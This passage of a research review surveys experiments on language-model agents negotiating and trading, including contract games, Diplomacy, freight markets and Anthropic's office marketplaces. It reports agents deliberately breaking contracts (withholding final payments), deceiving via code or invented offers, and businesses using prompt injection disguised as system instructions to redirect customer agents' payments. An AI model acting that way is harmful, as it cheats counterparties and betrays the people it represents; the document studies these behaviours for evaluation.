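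Two copies of this program reached mutually beneficial contracts even in the hardest environments, without revealing their private information. Language models generally did worse, and the gap widened as uncertainty grew. But the comparison favours the program. The researchers ran it with many values for the no-deal outcome and plotted the best reliable contracts it found, whereas each point for the language models is an average of three negotiations. The program was also given a formula for estimating the caterer's profit, which the language models had to work out for themselves. The result shows that a simple method could find good contracts, but not how much better a single run of it would do than a language model.

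Agents left out clauses for dealing with uncertainty unless the researchers prompted them to include some, although this is where language should have helped most. An agent can write, for example, that a missing pizza carries over to the next week, that two pastas may replace it, or that the customer may deduct its price. When prompted, the agents added more clauses, but these did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

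### Whether agents keep their contracts

For the second stage, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and had each model carry them out with one of the ideal players as its partner. This separates keeping a contract from negotiating one, but it doesn't show whether an agent would treat a contract it had negotiated itself differently.

When the partner was a conditional complier, the language models were the first to break the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As the caterer, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke it first in 16% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Claude Opus 5 in 42%. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after the caterer had delivered everything and could no longer retaliate.

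Breaking contracts was profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average value of $366 as the customer, compared with $344 for a conditional complier in the same position. In one published example, Claude Opus 5 as the caterer delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then stopped because it judged that losing those payments would cost less than continuing.

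Some breaches by caterers may have been accidents. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of caterers'. But bad luck doesn't explain the overall breach rate, because agents broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of meeting the terms as when it had a 55% chance.

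The agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, and the game had no penalty for breaking a contract. An agent that withheld the last payment was therefore doing what its prompt asked, as with the broken promises described earlier. Sajja and colleagues hold agents to a different standard. They argue that caterers will refuse contracts from a customer known to withhold the last payment, or charge it more, so being the kind of agent that keeps its word can earn a higher payoff overall. This argument holds only if caterers can tell in advance which kind of customer they have.

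The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompts, either forbidding agents to break a contract first or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again. These instructions cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. For comparison, the ideal conditional complier failed to meet the terms in 2.8% of games as the caterer. Both kinds of instruction also lowered the agents' payoffs. Customers' payoffs fell towards the conditional complier's, and caterers' fell well below it. Much of the models' earlier advantage had therefore come from cheating, and as caterers they were worse than the ideal player at doing business honestly.

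The second kind of prompt only described a continuing relationship. The agents never met their partners again, so the test shows that current models respond to a stated incentive but does not show how they would behave after learning that a breach has no consequences.

The models were better at protecting themselves. When a partner broke the contract immediately, they nearly always stopped cooperating too. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react as a caterer and lost $19.60 on average before it stopped.

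### Code or language

In the catering game, GPT-5.6 Sol's most common abuse was withholding the last payment when it played the customer. Software that held the customer's money and released it on delivery would have prevented this. The coded contracts in CT-Bench worked similarly, and models that often broke promises gained the most from them.

But code applies a rule even when circumstances have made it unreasonable. In CT-Bench, an agent that cannot hand over a chip it owes scores zero, which is sensible because agents can count their chips in advance. In the catering game, where half of a mozzarella order can go missing, the same rule would ruin honest caterers. A coded contract can make an exception for lost deliveries only if somebody thought to include one and the software can verify the loss. Wyse and colleagues likewise expect precise contracts to do less well when agents cannot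 foresee every outcome.

A contract in ordinary language can include an exception such as "unless the delivery is late through no fault of the caterer" and leave the details to a judge. A fair test of this approach needs both unforeseen events and a judge to enforce the contract, but CT-Bench had only the judge and ContractSim had only the events. Translating the agreements caused little trouble in either experiment. In ContractSim, a manual check found that the language model had translated every agreed contract correctly.

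However, those agreements were mostly lists of quantities and prices, and the agents had no reason to mislead the translator, whereas two companies in a dispute would each have one. An agent in the MIT competition used prompt injection to extract its counterpart's limits, and a party could try the same on a judge that reads the whole conversation. Putting payments and deadlines into code and leaving only the exceptions to a judge would reduce this risk, but the judge would still need evidence that only one party can see, such as what spoiled in the caterer's kitchen.

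### Agents that read each other's programs

Agents can also commit themselves through code without signing a contract. In the program equilibrium described earlier, for example, each player's program can read the other's before it acts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this idea by having language models write the programs. Because the program makes the moves, it doesn't matter that a language model may act differently from one run to the next.

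The researchers first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. The models read 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that it could not infer the answer from a label such as "TitForTat". The test covers only behaviour towards a fully cooperative partner, whereas an agent choosing its own program would also need to know how the other program responds to defection.

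In the main experiment, two agents running on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game. They then revised their programs and played again, ten times in all. Before each revision, an agent could read the program its opponent had last used. When the programs ran, each also received the other's current code and could act on it.

Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and gain a point for each coin of their own colour they collect, but lose two points whenever the opponent takes one of theirs.

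Every type of agent did best when paired with a cooperative one. Deceptive and purely selfish agents exploited cooperative partners, but the damage was moderate. Cooperative agents often wrote defences against what the opponent's last program had done. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit opponents more often and sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

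The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents found that simple strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, worked nearly as well as anything else, and these need only a record of past moves. Each match had ten rounds, so ordinary retaliation can support cooperation, and the results don't show that readable code was responsible for it. A single-round game would be a better test, because a program could then avoid exploitation only by reading the other's code.

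Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish agents took over regardless of the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mix.

These agents could be certain that the code they read was the code that would run. Companies would need a trusted third party to run both programs, and they might not want to publish a program that reveals the worst terms they would accept.

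## Language models tested against game-theoretic and rule-based negotiators

In the programming experiments above, language models wrote code that played for them. Researchers have also compared language models with negotiating programs that people wrote or trained. In addition, they have built hybrids in which an algorithm chooses each move and a language model puts it into words.

### A market for freight

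De Avila-Armenta and colleagues made the comparison in their simulated freight market, where shippers have goods to move and carriers have trucks. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets six turns per negotiation. On its turn, an agent can name a price, accept or reject, but it cannot send written messages. Carriers may only lower their prices from one turn to the next, and shippers may only raise theirs.

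A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers. Each shipper applies to the carrier that agreed to the lowest price, and each carrier keeps only the applicant that pays the most. Rejected shippers apply to their next choice, and so on.

A carrier earns the agreed price minus the route's reference price. A shipper earns what its goods sell for, minus the cost of the goods and their transport. An agent without a partner earns nothing. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, a carrier may ask from $1,850 to $2,150, so a careless carrier can lose $150. A shipper that buys goods for $2,000 and sells them for $5,000 makes a profit at any transport price below $3,000. Typical prices leave plenty of room for a deal, so the agents differ mainly in how good a price they get.

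The researchers built nine negotiating programs. The simplest, called R, follows a fixed schedule of concessions. A more sophisticated one, OPT2, fits a line to the other side's past offers to estimate what it will accept next. It then picks the price *x* with the highest expected value:

expected value = *P*(*x*) × *v*(*x*) + (1 − *P*(*x*)) × *V*

Here *P*(*x*) is the estimated chance that the other side accepts, *v*(*x*) is the value of the price on a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable) to 1 (the target), and *V* is the value of continuing to bargain. For the bicycle seller, $40 scores 0 and a target of $60 scores 1. Suppose continuing is worth 0.2. Asking for $56 with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.44, and asking for $50 with a 90% chance is worth 0.47, so the program asks for $50. A third program, ML2, used machine learning to imitate OPT2's offers and to learn when to accept.

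### How nine language models did

The researchers then added nine open-weight language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, one at a time. Each model played 40 simulated days as a carrier and 40 as a shipper. R, OPT2 and ML2 played on the model's side of the market, and all four negotiated with the same four programs on the other side, so the researchers could compare the model's earnings with those of its three rivals.

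| Agent | Days with a partner, as carrier | Average margin | Days with a partner, as shipper | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100% | $69 | 99% | $1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100% | $64 | 100% | $1,149 |
| R | 100% | −$61 | 100% | $1,163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | $25 | 97% | $1,264 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | −$21 | 100% | $909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 2.5% | $0 | 2.5% | $4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113 | 100% | $549 |
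| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | −$136 | 60% | $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −$88 | 100% | $585 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −$18 | 50% | $3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80% | −$64 | 97% | $463 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −$65 | 95% | $380 |

Nine language models each played two roles against three rivals, giving 54 comparisons. The language models did significantly worse in 42 comparisons and significantly better in four, and the other eight were inconclusive. Against two of the rivals, OPT2 and ML2, they did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

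All four wins came against R in the carrier role. R lost $61 a day on average as a carrier, so an agent that found no partner and earned nothing did better. Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 70B beat R largely by failing to make deals, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B beat it by getting better prices.

A model that took longer than 90 seconds to answer, and failed again on two retries, forfeited the negotiation. This rule ruined the results of DeepSeek-R1 70B, which took about 92 seconds on average to respond because the researchers' graphics card was too small to hold the whole model. Its results might have been very different on a faster computer. But the other eight models still lost at least 28 of their 32 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2.

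Some of the other models had trouble with the rules. DeepSeek-R1 7B once forfeited because it tried three times to accept an offer and each time included a price, which the required format did not allow. More often, the models agreed to poor prices. As carriers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B found a partner every day but lost more than $100 a day on average.

The study tested no closed frontier models, only models from 2024 and early 2025, and gave each only one version of the prompt. A stronger model might well compete with OPT2, since Llama 3.3 70B earned more as a shipper than any program in its market, although the difference was not statistically significant. Agents could exchange only prices, so the models could gain nothing from using language. The researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest.

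The algorithms also had weaknesses. In a separate tournament among the nine programs, one trained by reinforcement learning found a partner 62% of the time as a carrier when there were equal numbers of carriers and shippers. This fell to 16% when nine carriers competed for seven shippers. The program had trained by bargaining with one partner at a time, so its training never included losing a customer to a cheaper rival. R came last among the carriers in the balanced market but second among the shippers.

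*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which use statistics to update their beliefs, in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents captured the most surplus. GPT-4o agents could match people's earnings, but they did so through concessions that the other side was likely to accept, whereas people tended to insist on fair exchanges. An opponent could exploit an agent that concedes so readily.

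### Knowing what the other side wants

A language model might concede too much because it misjudges the other side, or because it makes poor use of what it knows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date, trade-in value and warranty. Random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side.

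In some versions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with instructions to use those priorities as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per version. In the next table, which covers only completed deals, a score of 0 is what an agent gets by walking away and a score of 1 is its ideal contract.

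| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average score in talks that reached agreement. The seller's score fell, which may have been chance, but a seller that used the information well should have gained. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer's average hardly changes (0.57 without the information and 0.56 with it), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained when only the seller had the information and the seller again did not, but the talks failed no more often.

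The agents did seem to understand the information. Another language model read their reasoning and identified what they believed about the other side. Among agents that had received the information, more than 70% of these beliefs were correct by about the middle of the negotiation. That mostly shows they had read their instructions. But agents without the information also did better than chance, so they must have inferred some preferences from the conversation.

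The agents had difficulty when they made offers. Suppose a luxury interior gives the buyer three points and takes one from the seller, while a later delivery gives the seller three points and takes one from the buyer. If they trade one for the other, each side gains two points overall. The sellers in this experiment tended to give the buyer the equivalent of the interior without getting the equivalent of the later delivery in return. On turns when an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, its offer usually left it no better off on its own main priorities, or worse off.

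When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers that did not (the average difference was less than $1,000). The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer by naming something to concede and something to demand in return. This did not bring the deals closer to the best available ones, and when both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, each agent proposed a sensible trade, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller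 replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

The prompts also stressed that reaching a deal was important, which may have encouraged agents to give way. Because both sides used the same model, a poor result could come from either agent's mistakes. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tries to avoid this second problem in price negotiations by having the test environment check an agent's decisions, instead of judging the agent by its results against another language model.

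### An algorithm that decides and a model that talks

If language models understand the other side but make weak offers, a different program could make the offers for them. The bicycle seller could use the simple program that lowers its price by $3 a step and have a language model write the messages. The model could explain the price or answer questions about the gears, but a persistent buyer could not persuade it to lower the price faster. The program would also have to check the messages, because the model might promise something that isn't part of the program's offer, such as a free lock.

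Cicero, a system from Meta, works on this principle in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres on a map of Europe. In each turn, they talk privately in pairs and then all move at once. One player's units can support another's, so most players need allies, but nothing obliges anyone to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero chooses its moves and messages:

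1. A planning algorithm predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far. It considers both how strong a move is and how likely people are to make it.
2. The algorithm chooses the best move for Cicero given those predictions.
3. It sets an "intent" for each message, consisting of a planned move for Cicero and one for the recipient. Cicero's part is the move it actually plans to make. For the recipient, the algorithm considers only moves that the recipient is likely to make, and picks the one that helps Cicero most.
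4. A language model turns the intent into a message. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
6. The algorithm recalculates the intents after every message that Cicero sends or receives. At the end of the turn, Cicero makes the latest planned move.

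The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, learned from the messages in 40,408 games between people. To teach it the link between messages and moves, the researchers needed to know which moves each message was about. They trained another model on exchanges in which the players seemed honest, and used it to estimate what each pair would have done if the conversation had stopped at that message. They couldn't rely on what the players did next, because players lie and change their minds.

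Experts then judged unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. Without the intents or information about the board, 76% of the messages fitted Cicero's plan. Adding information about the board raised this to 83%, and adding the intents as well raised it to 93%. The share that the experts considered particularly good rose from 21% to 29% and then 37%.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Since it both planned and talked in every game, these results don't show how much the talking contributed.

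### Whether Cicero won by talking

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English, messages restricted to moves, or random messages from old games. Messages restricted to moves helped the senders most, but gained them an average of only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more centres.

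Talk between copies of Cicero may matter less than talk with people, though, because all seven copies use the same planner and can predict each other fairly well without talking. The researchers therefore also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other places. A copy of Cicero won 20 of these games. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

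To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before the talks began and took Cicero's plans from its logs. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move it had not planned.

| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

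People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication.

But distrust of machines could explain part of the gap. The players knew that some of their opponents were AI, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's. Yet the researchers' software detected broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These rates are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were correct. People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. An agent that speaks for a company might meet the same suspicion, even if it writes well.

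Cicero's results show that an agent can do well in a mixed-motive game without being very persuasive if it plans well and its messages match its plans. Its language model was very small by current standards, so a modern one might persuade people more often.

### Solving a conversation as a game

Cicero's planner works with the fixed moves of a board game, but in an ordinary negotiation the possible messages are practically endless. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) handle this in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* by limiting the solver's choices to a short list of instructions for the language model, such as which tone to use or which day to propose for a meeting.

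The language model builds a tree of possible conversations by writing a message for each instruction, then a reply for each instruction the other side might follow, and so on. Another language model reads the end of each conversation and works out what each side gained. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation then searches the tree for an equilibrium. At each point, it calculates how much better each alternative instruction would have done and gradually gives more weight to the better ones. In the actual conversation, the language model follows the instruction that the algorithm selects.

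The researchers tested this with Google's PaLM 2 in three tasks: scheduling a meeting, trading fruit and debating a topic. They generated 200 games for each task and calculated how much a player would gain by adding the solver when neither side had been using it. They also calculated how much a player could still gain by switching to something else when both sides were using it. Both gains are measured in units of each game's payoff.

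| Task | Gain from adding the solver | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first gain was roughly four times the second, so a player would have good reason to adopt the solver and little reason to give it up. However, language models calculated the payoffs that the solver chose instructions to maximise, so the test doesn't show whether people would respond the same way. The language model also didn't always follow instructions clearly. In debates, another model could identify the intended style of argument in only 75 of 100 messages.

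Building the tree also takes a lot of computation. Four possible tones across four messages already give 4⁴ = 256 combinations of instructions, and the model could word each message in many ways. To reduce the computation, Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the solver's choice from the conversation so far. When players could choose between this network and an unguided language model, the equilibrium was to choose the network 76% of the time for fruit trading but only 44% for scheduling meetings, so the network lost the solver's advantage in scheduling.

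### What calculation adds

A language model's concessions can change with the wording of a conversation, whereas a concession formula always gives the same target for the same round and deadline. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tracked how several small OpenAI models changed their offers. GPT-4.1-mini conceded in much the same pattern in most situations, but it sometimes made large, badly placed concessions when it had both a conversation and background information. GPT-4o-mini conceded more when it could talk. Some models, particularly o4-mini, also invented alternative offers to strengthen their position.

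Calculation also helps when the right choice depends on what may happen several steps later. The planned trades in the car negotiations failed partly because neither agent allowed for the other's next move. In the catering experiment described earlier, language models fell further behind a simple concession program as uncertainty about prices and deliveries grew.

Game theory can also protect against exploitation, but only under narrow conditions. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, certain programs that learn by playing against themselves reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Language models have no such guarantee, and in the chip-trading game described earlier, GPT-4.1 kept most of its promises to a partner that broke nearly all of its own.

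But the guarantee doesn't extend to games that reward cooperation, as most negotiations do. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program could be superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy and still do poorly with several human players, because it had learned habits that human allies didn't share. They therefore penalised Cicero during training for straying too far from how people play. Gemp and colleagues' solver protects an agent only against the instructions on its list, so its analysis wouldn't cover an opponent that used prompt injection.

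### What calculation needs from language

Every algorithm in these experiments depends on information that someone must provide in advance. OPT2 needs a price range, a target and a fixed number of turns. Cicero's planner needs the rules of Diplomacy, and Gemp and colleagues' solver needs its list of instructions. A person buying a bicycle might say that they need it by Friday, would pay a little more for good brakes and don't care about the colour, which provides none of these inputs.

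A language model could turn that request into a list of issues and values, ask about anything missing, and pass the result to a solver.

Some evidence from other games suggests that this division of labour can work. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a study by Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues in which a language model wrote an explicit model of a game's rules, and a search algorithm used it to choose moves. In most of the games tested, this combination beat a language model that chose its moves directly. But a buyer's preferences, unlike a game's rules, are private and often vague. If the language model records that Friday delivery is worth $30 to the buyer when it is worth $5, even a perfect solver will pay $25 extra for it.

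Another approach is to teach the language model to use the calculations itself. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback based on measures such as the agent's bargaining power and the value of a deal to the agent. They report that bargaining improved substantially, both when the feedback was included in the prompt and when it was used for further training. Their tests covered nine settings, including some with deception or a monopoly.

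Newer models need less help with some of these tasks. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the flagship models avoided the loss-making contracts that older ones accepted. In the job-offer negotiations, some recent models did as well without the planning modules as with them. It is less clear that planning under uncertainty has improved, since the models that fell behind the simple program in the catering experiment were all released in 2026.

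## Agent marketplaces and open platforms

In most of the experiments above, researchers set each agent's goals and chose its partners. In a real market, an agent has to learn what its principal wants, find a partner among many, and agree on deals for goods that people then exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two such markets among its employees. Microsoft has simulated a larger one, and other agents interact on open platforms where researchers don't set the rules.

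### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Their answers became the agents' instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus or minus what their agent had earned or spent.

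The agents traded on Slack, an office messaging service. Software called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary English and could not consult their principals.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants would exchange the goods traded in it. They did not learn which of the four was real until they had completed a survey.

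In the real market, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They sold goods such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and arranged a free day out with an employee's dog. The volunteers then handed over the goods in person. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Agents can therefore complete ordinary purchases from start to finish. The share of the available surplus they realised is harder to determine, because calculating it would require everyone's reservation value for every item. More than 300 items went unsold, but some of them may have had no buyer willing to pay the seller's minimum.

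### What a better model was worth

In the mixed markets, participants were randomly assigned a model, so the researchers could estimate how much the model mattered. In the next table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
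| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as the seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as the buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The two price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets and compare prices for the same item. The average price was about $20, so using the better model gained either side roughly an eighth of the price. In the most striking case, the same buyer bought a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates are less certain than the first result because only completed deals have a price. Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

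Much of this advantage came at other people's expense. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's gain of $2.45 nearly cancel out, and the price rises by only 23 cents. The extra deals may also have come partly from other participants. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged 199. With only four markets, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that better agents increased the total number of deals.

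### Whether people noticed

Participants ranked the results of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average fairness ratings were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

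Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, but the sample of 28 people is too small to be sure. If people really preferred Opus's results 61% of the time, as these 28 did, a test of this size would usually fail to detect it. The fairness scale also ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 as the midpoint. If the ends stood for buyer and seller, ratings for a weak agent that sold for too little and paid too much could still average 4.

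But people may well find such a disadvantage hard to see. The bundles contained different goods, so a $2.50 difference on one item could easily go unnoticed. In an ordinary market, people would see only their own agent's deals and have nothing to compare them with.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others wanted one that started with low offers and negotiated hard. One participant asked for and received an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. Claude read the interviews and classified the instructions as aggressive or not.

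Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid an estimated 56 cents more, which was also not statistically significant.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model mattered much more than the instructions. However, the p-value of 0.778 for buyers implies a wide margin of error. The data are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anywhere from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, a range that includes the $2.45 saving from having Opus. The experiment therefore cannot show that tough instructions are useless. In the much larger MIT competition described earlier, the instructions people gave their agents did make a difference.

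### Trading books

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check how well each agent had inferred its principal's reading preferences.

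The agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, and missing information about people hurt the market more than poor trading did. An agent can therefore trade skilfully and still end up with a book its principal likes less. If it swaps one book for another that it ranks higher, and has a 61% chance of being right about that pair, there is a 39% chance that its principal would have preferred the original book.

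In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had the board. One more question in the interview would have prevented the mistake.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This evidence is stronger than Project Deal's, which ran each arrangement only twice. But the size of each effect depends on how different the tested models and instructions were, and an untested prompt could still have a larger effect.

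### How the office markets differ from the laboratory

Unlike the bargaining experiments described earlier, both markets used real goods and people's own preferences. But they were easier in other ways. The median price in Project Deal was $12, and the company had supplied the money. One participant wanted his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers. An agent acting for a business would often face a counterpart with much more to gain from hard bargaining or deception.

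Breach was also unlikely, because the traders were colleagues who exchanged the goods in person and would see each other at work afterwards. The agents only had to agree on terms, and people carried out the deals. Unlike the agents in the catering experiment, they could not withhold a payment or a delivery.

Anthropic studied its own models and staff, and because it sells AI models, it has a commercial interest in finding that better ones are worth having. It published its statistical estimates and described Project Deal as a pilot with self-selected participants. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a commentary on the project, adds that they were technologically sophisticated. Every agent was a version of Claude, so the results resemble self-play and don't show how Claude would do against another company's agents.

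### A simulated town of restaurants

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market with competing businesses and no human participants. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, question the businesses' agents, receive formal proposals and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The order is worth nothing to the customer unless the restaurant provides everything, so the customer's gain is

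*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of a fully satisfactory order, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a suitable one for $18 gives the customer a gain of $22, while the same meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating gives a loss of $18.

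When the search always returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Conversation helped because the agents could ask about features the customer needed, such as outdoor seating, which that rule ignores.

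When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

### Fast offers and false claims

Bansal and colleagues also found that agents favoured the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first of three proposals 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors (60% compared with 13.3%).

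They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from fast replies than from better products or lower prices. How well the test supports this depends on how much the proposals differed. In a companion test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical in this test too, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first proposal. Still, the agents could not have known in advance that waiting was pointless, and accepting the first proposal would hurt customers in a market where quality varied. A stronger test would make the later proposals cheaper. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them all at once.

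In another test, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions about a Michelin listing, thousands of happy customers, or food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which had worked so well in the MIT competition. They added text disguised as a system instruction to choose their restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these methods. GPT-4.1 also resisted them well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the stronger form of prompt injection. GPT-4o and the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. The two open models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.

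All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The agents also did not learn from experience, so customers could not avoid a restaurant that had cheated them, and dishonest businesses could not try new tricks after their first ones failed. It is therefore hard to say whether a continuing market would favour dishonest businesses or their customers.

### When some people have better agents

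Differences between agents could increase inequality between people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists greater inequality among the risks of markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Project Deal gives a rough idea of the amounts. The average participant made 5.4 deals in the real market, counting both purchases and sales. Losing about $2.50 on each would add up to roughly $14, on a budget of $100.

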